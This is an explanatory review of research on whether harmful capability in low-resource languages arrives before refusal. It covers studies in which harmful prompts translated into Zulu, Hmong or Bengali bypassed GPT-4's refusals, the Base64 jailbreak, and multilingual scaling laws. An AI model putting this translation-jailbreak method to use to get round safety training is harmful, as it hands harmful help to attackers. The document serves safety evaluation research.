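# Language Ability and Refusal in Low-Resource Languages: Does Harmful Capability Arrive First as Training Data Grows?

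## The question: which comes first, harmful capability or refusal?

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The model gains most of its command of grammar and facts at this stage. Safety training comes later and uses far less data. Developers give the model examples of harmful requests with suitable replies, then reward it for the kinds of answers that human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *LSR* (2026), a set of safety tests for West African languages, describes this combination as the usual one.

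Safety training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb, and still answer harmless ones, such as a question about the history of mining. Researchers therefore need to measure the refusal rate for each kind of request. A model that refused every request in Swahili would score perfectly on the harmful ones, but its over-refusal, meaning its refusal of harmless requests, would make it useless to Swahili speakers.

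Pretraining and safety training both rely on English, but safety training does so more heavily. English is the language of 49.7% of websites whose language is known, according to W3Techs (2026), followed by Spanish and German at about 6% each, so a web-scale collection contains some text in many languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes safety training as done largely in English, on the assumption that the results carry over to other languages.

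Researchers sort languages into resource tiers by how much training text exists for them. They usually measure this using Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which many developers draw pretraining text. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive (English, German and Japanese, for example), medium-resource between 0.1% and 1% (Arabic, Korean, Hindi), and low-resource below 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba). Shares vary widely within the low-resource tier. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) gives Swahili 0.0095% of the archive, Zulu 0.0011% and Xhosa 0.0007%, so Swahili's share is more than thirteen times Xhosa's. These figures are rough because Common Crawl counts pages, not words, and classifies each page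 by the main language an automatic detector finds.

### Two thresholds on one axis

A developer could train the same model repeatedly, each time with more text in one low-resource language and everything else held fixed, including the safety training. With almost no text in the language, the model can neither help nor harm anyone who writes in it, but with plenty it should behave much as it does in English. The capability threshold is the amount of text at which the model becomes able to give usable harmful help in the language. The refusal threshold is the amount at which it starts refusing harmful requests in that language about as reliably as it does in English.

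Each ability probably develops gradually, along an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs and levels off, so any threshold on the curve has to be chosen. Suppose the model reaches the capability threshold when it could usefully answer half of a set of harmful requests if it never refused, and the refusal threshold when its refusal rate comes within five percentage points of the English rate. The numbers below are invented, including the English refusal rate of 99%. Data is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

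| Text in the language (invented) | Could answer usefully | Refuses | Usable harmful answers | Refusal gap with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 5% | 10% | about 5% | 89 points |
| 100 million tokens | 50% | 30% | 35% | 69 points |
| 300 million tokens | 80% | 60% | 32% | 39 points |
| 1 billion tokens | 95% | 95% | about 5% | 4 points |
| 10 billion tokens | 99% | 99% | about 1% | 0 points |

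The fourth column gives the rate of usable harmful answers, calculated as *C* × (1 − *R*), where *C* is the share of requests the model could answer and *R* is the share it refuses. This assumes the two are independent, which they may well not be, since the requests a model interprets most accurately might also be the ones it identifies as harmful.

In this made-up case, the capability threshold is 100 million tokens and the refusal threshold is 1 billion. The data gap is the tenfold increase in text between them, during which the model can do harm in the language but does not yet refuse as it would in English. The refusal gap is the difference between one model's refusal rates in English and in the other language at one moment. It is widest in the top row, where the model is too weak to be useful, so a large refusal gap does not by itself show that harmful capability has arrived. A low rate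 of harmful answers does not show that refusal has arrived either, because incompetence can also keep the rate low. That is why the rate is about 5% at 10 million tokens, the same as at 1 billion, where the model refuses.

Most studies measure only the refusal gap, by putting the same harmful requests to finished models in several languages and comparing the results. Aziz and colleagues found that three open models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. A practical reason for this approach is that developers rarely publish how much text in each language went into a model, as Aziz and colleagues point out, so outsiders rely on each language's share of Common Crawl. No published study appears to have varied the amount of pretraining text in one language and tracked both harmful capability and refusal as it grew. The closest substitute is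 to compare many languages within one model, ordered from least to most text, and treat them as stages in the growth of a single language's data. This is informative but risky, because languages such as Zulu and Bengali also differ in script, in their related languages and in how well translation software handles them.

Harmful capability could arrive before refusal, at the same time, or after it. If capability comes first, adding text makes the model more dangerous in that language until refusal catches up, which might never happen if no amount of ordinary text brings refusal up to the English level. If the two arrive together, whatever lets the model understand a harmful request well enough to answer it also lets its English safety training take effect, and the data gap is close to zero. Refusal could come first if a model picks out a few alarming words in a language it can barely write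 and declines. This order is the safest, but it is easy to confuse with a model that declines everything it cannot follow, which is why the refusal rate on harmless requests matters.

The refusal threshold also depends on the developer's choices. Adding safety examples in Zulu would reduce the amount of Zulu pretraining text needed to reach it. The data gap therefore depends on both the language and the training recipe.

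### How the question arose

The idea behind the question predates the work on low-resource languages by a few months. In July 2023, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave two explanations for why jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a safety-trained model to answer requests it would normally refuse, work. One was "mismatched generalization". Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities in areas where nobody has taught it to refuse. It answers requests in those areas without the safety behaviour.

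Their clearest case involved Base64, a standard way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller of two OpenAI models, mostly could not read it. When given encoded harmful requests, 91% of its replies were unclear or off-topic, and 3% were harmful. GPT-4, the larger model, could read Base64 and gave on-topic harmful answers to 34% of the requests, compared with 3% when the same requests were in plain English. The ability to read Base64 therefore appeared before the matching refusal, although this came with a larger model overall rather than more data in one language. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because each new ability needs its own safety coverage. They also mentioned claims that safety training generalises across languages, but advised caution about how far it does.

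Three groups tested natural languages that October. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used test set, into twelve languages. They gave the translations to GPT-4, translated its replies back into English and sorted them by hand. A reply counted as a bypass if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harm or offered at least one step towards it. It counted as a rejection if GPT-4 declined or said it did not understand the language. They labelled all other replies unclear. The tiers below are from the study.

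| Language | Tier | Bypass | Rejection | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | medium | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | medium | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hebrew | medium | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| Ukrainian | medium | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
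| Hindi | high | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Arabic | high | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| Mandarin | high | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Italian | high | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | high | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The 79% figure that people usually quote from the study is not in the table. It is the share of instructions for which at least one of the four low-resource translations produced a bypass. The average for a single low-resource language is 35%, so the 79% should not be used to describe GPT-4's behaviour in any one language. Counting this way suits a worst case, in which an attacker tries several languages and keeps whatever works, but it raises the number because each language gives the attacker another chance. If success in each of the four languages were independent, rates of 53%, 43%, 29% and 16% would combine to about 84%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues,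 2026) gives the general form for equal chances: with probability *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore reaches about 60% over 90 attempts.

Two-thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani fell in the unclear column. Yong and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes repeated phrases or produced nonsense, sometimes named the language or translated the request into English instead of responding to it, and sometimes misread a word, taking "script" in a request about hacking to mean the script of a play. They did not work out how much of this came from bad translation of the requests and how much from GPT-4's weak command of the languages. If the unclear replies are left out, GPT-4 engaged with 86% of the requests in Hmong and 76% in Zulu. GPT-4 seems to have had hardly any working refusal in Hmong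 and not much ability either.

It is less certain how much harm the bypasses could have done. The study's standard for success was low, and one of its examples is a Zulu reply explaining that a virtual private network lets people get round government censorship. Yong and colleagues judged many of the replies coherent and harmful, though less detailed than what GPT-4 produced under a jailbreak written in English. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result, they found the full replies "generally vacuous or incoherent". Nguyen and colleagues repeated the exercise with the same four languages on three small open models. Taking the best of four replies to each request, they found one without any stock refusal phrase in 96.0% of cases, but only 2.7% passed a judge that required a specific and convincing answer. Those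 models are far weaker than GPT-4, so the retest does not overturn the original result, but it does show that the share of replies that avoid refusal can be far higher than the share that give harmful help. The low rejection rates in Zulu and Hmong are solid evidence that refusal had broken down, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 had crossed the capability threshold in those languages.

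Newer models still give off-target replies. *TukaBench* (2026), a test set for African languages that covers models as recent as GPT-5.2, records many replies that are neither harmful nor refusals. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that tests built on free-form replies in languages that models handle poorly often confuse safety with grammatical failure.

### MultiJail and the threefold difference

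The second October study, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), used better translations. The team took 15 harmful English prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection of adversarial conversations released by the AI company Anthropic. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages, three per tier, and other native speakers checked a sample. The resulting test set, MultiJail, has 3,150 prompts, including the English originals, and later work on the subject often uses it. The team ran it on ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 Turbo model) and GPT-4, translated the replies into English, and had GPT-4 label each one safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or not natural language). In a pilot with 30 languages, GPT-4's labels had agreed closely with human ones.

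In English, ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time. ChatGPT's rate was 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource languages. GPT-4's rates were 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. The low-resource rate was 3.4 times the high-resource rate for ChatGPT and 2.8 times for GPT-4. The summary "about three times as likely" comes from these ratios.

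A language's resource tier predicts its unsafe rate only loosely. The low-resource average covers three languages, and ChatGPT's is high mainly because of Bengali, where its unsafe rate was 28.3%, compared with 8.6% in Javanese and 7.9% in Swahili. Without Bengali, ChatGPT's low-resource average would fall to 8.3%, below the average for the medium tier, which includes Thai at 18.1%. GPT-4's results depend less on Bengali, since its unsafe rates in Javanese (11.4%) and Swahili (6.4%) both exceeded those in every medium-resource language tested.

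GPT-4's unsafe rate in low-resource languages averages 35% in Yong and colleagues' study and 10% in Deng and colleagues', and much of the gap comes from how each study defines low-resource. Deng and colleagues used the Common Crawl cut-offs, which make Bengali low-resource and Hindi and Arabic medium. Yong and colleagues used an older classification based on how much labelled and unlabelled data a language has. It puts Bengali in the middle and Hindi and Arabic at the top, and keeps the bottom tier for languages with less data, such as Zulu, which has about a ninth of Swahili's share of the web archive. Both studies tested the same version of GPT-4, and their results are close in every language they share except Thai. Yong and colleagues found unsafe rates of 13.3% in Bengali, 3.7% in Arabic and 2.7% in Mandarin, while Deng and colleagues found 12.7%, 3.5% and 3.5%. For Thai, the rates were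 10.4% and 5.1%.

The GPT-4 results tentatively suggest that harmful capability arrives before refusal. In Hmong and Guarani, most replies made no sense as answers. In Zulu, about half engaged with the harmful request, compared with about an eighth in Bengali and almost none in Italian. MultiJail also tested a model that may have had weaker language ability, the chat version of Meta's open model Llama 2. Its unsafe rate was lower in low-resource languages (1.7%) than in medium-resource ones (4.6%), but a third of its low-resource replies were invalid. Deng and colleagues did not credit the low rate to safety because they could not tell how much of it came from safe behaviour and how much from the model producing more invalid replies. These results also compare different languages in finished models, and following Zulu alone from a million training tokens to a billion could show a different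 pattern.

### Does ability spread further than safety training?

Both teams attributed their results to mismatched generalization. They argued that GPT-4 had learned enough Zulu in pretraining to respond to requests, but that its safety training had contained little or no Zulu. The third study from that October, *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), tested four widely used models and also found more unsafe answers outside English, but reported that some of the effect of English safety training carried over. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the explanation as a contrast between abilities learned from extensive data and safety behaviour that overfits to a limited set of examples.

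It is still a hypothesis, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data and outsiders can confirm it only indirectly. Base64 provides some support. The GPT-4 version that Yong and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of encoded requests, and they suspected that OpenAI had since added safeguards against that method, which would mean that targeted safety work closed that gap.

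The main rival explanation is weak comprehension. A model that only partly understands a Zulu request may miss that it is harmful and respond to its surface wording. Evidence from Bengali suggests that this is not the full explanation. GPT-4's Bengali was good enough that only 4% to 6% of its replies were invalid or unclear, yet it refused clearly less often than in English. A strict reading of mismatched generalization also has trouble explaining the Italian results. GPT-4 refused as reliably in Italian as in English, even though OpenAI's safety data probably contained far less Italian, so refusal must spread to some languages largely on its own.

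The two explanations imply different data gaps. If narrow safety training is the cause, more Zulu text makes the model more capable in Zulu but does little for refusal until the model also gets Zulu safety examples. If poor comprehension is the cause, more Zulu text improves both capability and refusal, and the gap should be short.

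## How ability in a low-resource language grows with training data

More Zulu text makes a model better at Zulu, but a larger model, text in related languages and large amounts of English can all partly substitute for it. The capability threshold for Zulu therefore depends on the model's size and its other training data. Researchers estimate each factor's contribution with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs and used to predict the results of new ones.

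### What a scaling law predicts

Most scaling laws predict loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token. If the model gave the right token a probability of one in four, the loss for that token is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If it gave the right token a probability of one, the loss is zero. Researchers average this over text that they kept out of training. The usual formula, the Chinchilla law, is:

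```
L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β
```

*N* is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can get below, because natural text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. A larger model shrinks only the second term and more text shrinks only the third, so a very large model trained on very little text still has a high loss.

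Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues extended this formula to many languages at once in *ATLAS* (October 2025). They ran 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The training text covered more than 400 languages and came from MADLAD-400, a corpus built from Common Crawl. They measured loss in 48 of these languages, adjusting for differences in how each language's text is split into tokens.

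Their fits for models trained on one language show how slowly more text helps. For Swahili, α and β are both 0.26, so ten times as much text removes about 45% of the data term. For English, β is 0.41, and the same increase removes about 61%. Going from 77 million Swahili tokens to 770 million lowers the data term from 2.2 to 1.2, and 7.7 billion would lower it to about 0.66. MADLAD-400 has only 770 million Swahili tokens, 0.03% of its English total, so a developer using that corpus would have to repeat text to train on more than that.

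The fitted constants for individual languages are imprecise. Longpre and colleagues describe the curves for six languages as nearly parallel, yet the fitted exponents range from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French. The fitted loss floor for Swahili is zero, probably because none of the Swahili runs came close to the true floor. The general shape of the curves is more reliable. Loss falls smoothly, by less and less, with no sudden drop at which the model acquires the language.

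### Counting repeated text and text in other languages

ATLAS keeps the Chinchilla formula but replaces *D* with an effective amount of data, made up of three terms:

```
D_eff =  S(D_t; U_t)                  the language's own text
       + Σ τ_i × S(D_i; U_i)          a few chosen other languages
       + τ_other × S(D_other; U_other)   all remaining text
```

Each τ is a transfer weight, the value of a token in another language relative to a token in the target language. The middle term can include the languages most likely to help, such as close relatives, but Longpre and colleagues got better results by using the three languages there that appeared most heavily alongside the target in their training mixtures.

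*S* is a saturation function, which discounts repeated text. *U* is the number of distinct tokens available and *D* is the number the model trains on, counting repeats:

```
S(D; U) = D                                        if D ≤ U
S(D; U) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]      if D > U
```

The first pass through the text counts in full, and each later pass counts for less, at a rate set by the repetition parameter λ. Suppose a language has 1 billion distinct tokens, the model goes through them five times, and λ is 0.5. The 5 billion training tokens then count as 1 + (1 − e^(−2))/0.5 billion, or about 2.7 billion. If the model also trains on 1 trillion unrepeated tokens in other languages, at a transfer weight of 0.01, those count as another 10 billion.

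| Source of text (all values invented) | Training tokens | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The language itself | 5 billion | 2.7 billion |
| All other languages | 1 trillion | 10 billion |
| Total | 1.005 trillion | 12.7 billion |

Nearly four-fifths of the effective data comes from other languages, even though each token in those languages counts only a hundredth as much as a token in the target language.

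Longpre and colleagues do not report their fitted values for λ or the transfer weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Their saturation function adapts one from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which found that repeated tokens lose most of their value after about 15 repetitions. In the ATLAS form, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.07, at which repeated data keeps its value for much longer than at 0.5.

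| Passes through 1 billion distinct tokens | Effective tokens if λ = 0.5 (invented) | Effective tokens if λ = 0.07 (from the 2023 fit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | 1.8 billion | 2.0 billion |
| 5 | 2.7 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 10 | 3.0 billion | 7.8 billion |
| Unlimited | 3.0 billion | about 16 billion |

More recent measurements fall between the two columns. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated text with fresh text directly. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. At the smaller budgets, five passes through 1 billion tokens would therefore count as roughly 3 billion fresh tokens.

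Chai and Xiong also found that repeated passes over the same text can leave a model worse than a single pass does, which no saturation function of this kind can represent. This happened in about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass, mostly runs with heavy repetition and little distinct text per parameter. For the smallest languages, then, more training on the same pages can reduce ability.

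Even without knowing the transfer weights, we can calculate how large they must be for other languages to contribute more than a language's own text. Longpre and colleagues trained multilingual models on 1 trillion tokens using Unimax, a sampling scheme that raises the share of smaller languages. Swahili made up 0.72% of the mixture, or about 7.2 billion tokens, which is roughly nine passes through the available text. Discounted for repetition, those tokens would count as 2.3 billion at a λ of 0.5 and 5.7 billion at a λ of 0.07. The other 993 billion tokens would contribute more than Swahili's own if their average transfer weight were above about 0.2% in the first case or 0.6% in the second. Zulu made up only 0.065% of the mixture, or about 650 million tokens. Even if all of those counted in full, other languages would contribute more at an average transfer weight of 0.07%.

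A developer could therefore move a model past the capability threshold in Zulu by training on more non-Zulu data, without adding any Zulu text. A threshold stated as "100 million tokens of Zulu" would apply only to one training recipe and would probably fall as models grow.

### How well the law predicts new runs

The case for counting other languages' text rests on how well ATLAS predicts training runs it was not fitted to. Longpre and colleagues scored each law by *R*², the share of the variation in loss that it accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average. They compared ATLAS with Chinchilla and with a multilingual law published in 2024 by He, Benhaim and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* based that law on the hypothesis that a language family's loss depends only on that family's own share of the training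 mixture.

| Law | Random held-out runs | Largest models | New language mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| He and colleagues | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, own language's text only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, adding all other text as one term | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, adding separate weights for three languages | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Predictions for large models went from useless to good when a single term was added for all other text. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis of He and colleagues that other language families do not matter. The single term was not enough for new mixtures, however, where ATLAS predicted better than the 2024 law only when it gave individual languages their own weights. So the choice of other languages in the mixture matters, as well as the amount of text in them.

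These scores average over eight languages, of which only Swahili is low-resource, so they are weak evidence about Zulu or Hmong. They also show that other text affects loss, but not that it always helps. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), a rival method, objects that the transfer weights in ATLAS are chosen only because they fit the data best. It instead uses a technique from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

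ATLAS did less well when another team refitted it to a different kind of model. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained models that contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only one of them for each token at each layer. They developed their own law, which accounts for the numbers of experts and languages, and its prediction error on held-out configurations was 65% lower than that of the standard version of ATLAS. Their law still uses the ATLAS treatment of repetition, without which the error on their largest run was almost twice as high.

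In an earlier study, from 2023, Chang, Arnett and colleagues examined 250 languages using much smaller models, of about 45 million parameters. According to Dag and colleagues' summary of that study, the benefits of multilingual training were uneven and depended on the amount of data, the combination of languages and the size of the model.

### Which languages help which

Longpre and colleagues also produced a table of how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others. To measure one pair, they trained a model of 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of a target language. They trained a second model on an even mix of the target and a source language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. With that count as *T*, in billions, the score is:

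```
transfer score = −(T − 84) / 42
```

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, it has trained on the same 42 billion in the target language, so the source text made no difference and the score is 0. If it needs only 42 billion in total, each source token helped as much as a target token, and the score is 1. A negative score means the source text slowed learning of the target language.

English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of the 30 target languages in the main version of the table, followed by French (16), Spanish (13) and, less predictably, Hebrew (11). In *ATLAS*, their later summary of the work, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) give examples that follow language families more closely: Swedish and German help Norwegian, and Indonesian helps Malay. Sharing a script or a language family went with better scores. The difference was larger for script, with pairs averaging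 −0.23 if they shared one and −0.39 if they did not. Longpre and colleagues suggest that languages with the same script benefit from shared word fragments.

Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost uncorrelated with how much it was helped in return (correlation −0.11). Related languages that share a script, such as French and Spanish, tended to help each other about equally, while in pairs such as Chinese and Farsi, one language helped the other more than it was helped in return.

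The score mainly describes languages that already have plenty of text, because its baseline of 42 billion tokens is about 55 times the size of all the Swahili text in MADLAD-400. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the negative averages and the idea that a low-resource language gets most of its ability from other languages. Longpre and colleagues found that the scores improve as models get larger or train on fewer tokens, which suggests that other languages' text is more useful when a language has little of its own.

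The table is also least reliable for low-resource languages, which matter most here. The team measured about 80 pairs directly, all among ten languages of which Hindi has the least text. They estimated the rest with a statistical model that used the effect of further training on one language at a time. The model predicted the pairs they could check well (*R*² of 0.85), but none of those pairs included a low-resource language. The result that Urdu and Pashto interfere with every other language is one of the model's estimates.

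Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested more directly whether a related language helps more. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Slavic languages and on languages written in Cyrillic, adding English, Russian or both as a large helper language. English and Russian worked equally well until the helper made up about half of the training text. Once it made up 60% or more, leaving less text for the small languages, Russian was slightly better. Using both gave the lowest loss throughout. A closely related helper seems to matter most when a language has very little text, which suggests that Xhosa would help Zulu more than English would if more Xhosa text were available.

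In another experiment, Foroutan and colleagues kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text fixed and added up to 135 billion tokens of English. The average loss in the other languages hardly changed. Those languages had about 3 billion tokens each on average, far more than Zulu has, so the result suggests that adding English neither harms nor noticeably helps well-supplied languages on average, but it doesn't show how English affects the smallest ones.

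### The cost of adding languages

Every language that a developer adds competes for space in the model, an effect that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it with a second formula, in which *K* is the number of languages, sampled equally:

```
L = L_∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D_t^β
```

Longpre and Ebrahimi estimated φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04, so doubling the number of languages raises the model-size term by about 8% and lowers the data term by about 3%. The languages have to share the model's capacity, but each needs slightly less text of its own. They calculate that doubling the number of languages without raising the loss in any of them requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total, which leaves each language with 83% of the text it had before. The calculation ignores repetition and assumes that every language can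 supply an equal share of the text, which low-resource languages cannot do.

Foroutan and colleagues found an even smaller penalty. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on between 25 and 400 non-English languages, keeping English at 40% of the text. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When small languages were given a larger share than they have on the web, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707. The team attributes this rise to limited model capacity and noisy text in small languages, not to the number of languages itself.

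Dag and colleagues held fixed the amount of text a model read in a language and varied the rest of the training mixture. Going from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss in the original 12 by an average of 0.080 in ordinary models and 0.014 in models with 32 experts. The timing is more informative for low-resource languages. In sparse models with 190 million active parameters, the 200-language mixture gave a lower loss than the 12-language one after 2 billion training tokens and a higher loss from 4 billion onwards. English, which had the largest share, had supplied about 114 million tokens at the first point and 227 million at the second. Text in other languages therefore helped until the model had read roughly 100 million tokens per language, and hurt after that. The crossover would probably be higher in larger models.

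The same study compared models covering 50 languages with models covering 200 and separated the results by resource tier. In ordinary models, the expansion slightly reduced performance on the 16 low-resource languages (by 0.022). In models with 32 experts, it improved performance on those languages by about as much (0.018), while performance on high-resource languages still fell slightly.

### Why lower loss does not fix when a task becomes possible

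A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, and loss is only a rough guide to that. The clearest evidence comes from Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They continued pretraining existing English-centred models on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, using 4.5 to 4.7 billion tokens of each. One version of each model trained only on the new language, and the other trained on a mix that was 20% English. The table gives each version's perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) and its average score on multiple-choice tests in the new language.

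| Model and language | Perplexity, with English | Perplexity, without | Score before | Score, with English | Score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 | 3.58 | 27.4 | 34.1 | 28.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 | 2.79 | 29.5 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 | 1.82 | 42.3 | 55.8 | 54.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 | 2.12 | 32.5 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 | 3.05 | 26.7 | 30.8 | 26.9 |

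The two versions predict text about equally well, but the one that kept some English does better on every test. In Indonesian, the other version had better perplexity but scored almost four points lower, barely improving on the original model.

Elhady and colleagues traced the difference to the ability to work out a task from a few examples, which isn't tied to any one language. Llama 2 could already do this with tasks such as picking the largest of three numbers. Training on Basque alone nearly eliminated this ability within the first few steps, and it only partly recovered. A model that has lost it can write better Basque and still fail to answer questions in the test's format. Including English text in only the first 10% of training was enough to preserve the ability.

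The closest result to a measured data threshold also comes from the Basque run. When the training data included English, the smaller Llama 2 model's score jumped by 8 points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000. Given the batch size, those steps correspond to roughly 1.7 to 3.4 billion tokens of Basque. Perplexity fell smoothly over the same period, and the jump did not occur without English. This figure is not a general threshold, because Llama 3.1 scored higher in Basque before any of this training than the smaller Llama 2 did after it. Nobody appears to have measured how many tokens of a language a model needs for a given task by varying only that number.

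Other recent work also finds that loss and ability don't always change together, though the evidence is weaker. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared models that used 54 different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Loss had no significant relationship with accuracy on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. However, average accuracy was clearly above chance in only three of the six languages, so the test had little ability to detect a relationship. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) followed models through pretraining and checked whether they gave consistent factual answers across languages. For languages that share a script, consistency reached 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion tokens and then hardly changed, while accuracy continued to improve substantially. For languages with different scripts, consistency rose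 by only 0.04 to 0.07.

Token counts are a poor way to compare the amount of training data across languages. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, found that a sentence in a low-resource language generally takes several times as many tokens as its English equivalent, so a billion tokens of such a language contain much less content than a billion tokens of English. In *The Token Tax* (2025), ten models scored an average of 30 percentage points lower in African languages than in English on questions in subjects such as geography and economics. Accuracy fell as the number of tokens per word rose in all 50 of the study's comparisons, although only 12 of these relationships remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop of 8 to 18.5 points. According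 to the paper, part of this association probably reflects a shortage of training text, since languages with little text also tend to get poorer tokenizers.

### How fast the text is growing

Open web corpora have quickly expanded to cover more languages. Longpre and colleagues could sample about 420 languages from MADLAD-400, while FineWeb2, a 2025 corpus, gave Foroutan and colleagues access to as many as 1,834. These counts don't measure how much text each language has. The corpora are also filtered and tokenized differently, so it is hard to calculate a growth rate by comparing them. Some of the apparent growth probably comes from better detection of pages that were already online.

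Most of these languages still have very little training text. Dag and colleagues trained their largest model on 68.7 billion tokens in 200 languages, most of them chosen because they have the most text in FineWeb2. The model went through the available text more than four times for 137 of the 200. The run used an average of about 340 million tokens per language, and fewer for the smaller languages, so those 137 must have had fewer than about 86 million distinct training tokens each on average. By Chai and Xiong's estimates, extra passes start to lose much of their value in this range of repetition.

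The amount of training data available in a language depends on the effort and money that go into collecting its text, as well as on how much its speakers write. The Basque corpus that Elhady and colleagues used contains 4.7 billion tokens of high-quality text, about six times the Swahili in MADLAD-400, although Swahili has many times more speakers. The two counts come from different tokenizers, so the true ratio may be smaller.

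Developers can also produce text by machine-translating English or by having a stronger model write it. This could add billions of tokens quickly, but a translation system trained on very little Zulu will pass on its mistakes, and its output will cover the topics that English writers chose. None of the scaling laws above has a separate term for such text, so we can't use them to calculate how many translated tokens are worth one natural token. Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text loses its value faster when it is repeated. If machine-made text is more predictable than human writing, as seems likely, it can be repeated fewer times before it stops being useful.

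Because of this shortage, anyone building a model for a low-resource language will usually do better to start from one already trained on English. Longpre and colleagues compared training a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on one language with continuing to train an existing multilingual model. Training from scratch gave better results only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. For Swahili, even 144 billion tokens would require about 187 passes through all the Swahili text in MADLAD-400.

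## When ability in a language becomes harmful capability

To give harmful help in Zulu, a model has to understand the request, draw on the relevant knowledge (much of which it learned in English) and write an answer that the person can use. The share of requests for which it can do all of this is:

```
C = U × K × W
```

*U* is the share of harmful requests that the model understands. *K* is the share of understood requests for which it can recall the necessary knowledge, and *W* is the share of those for which it can then write a usable answer. *C*, the same quantity as in the opening section, is the product of these three shares. With invented values of 80% for *U*, 75% for *K* and 50% for *W*, *C* is 30%.

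The three factors probably grow at different rates as a developer adds text. Common words and grammatical patterns appear often even in a small corpus. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites research in which models with 100 million parameters matched the linguistic skills of models with 70 billion. Any particular fact appears much less often. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) similarly argues that linguistic ability generalises, while factual recall depends on having seen the specific fact. A small Zulu corpus may contain nothing about a specialised technical subject, so *K* depends largely on whether the model can use its English knowledge when someone asks in Zulu.

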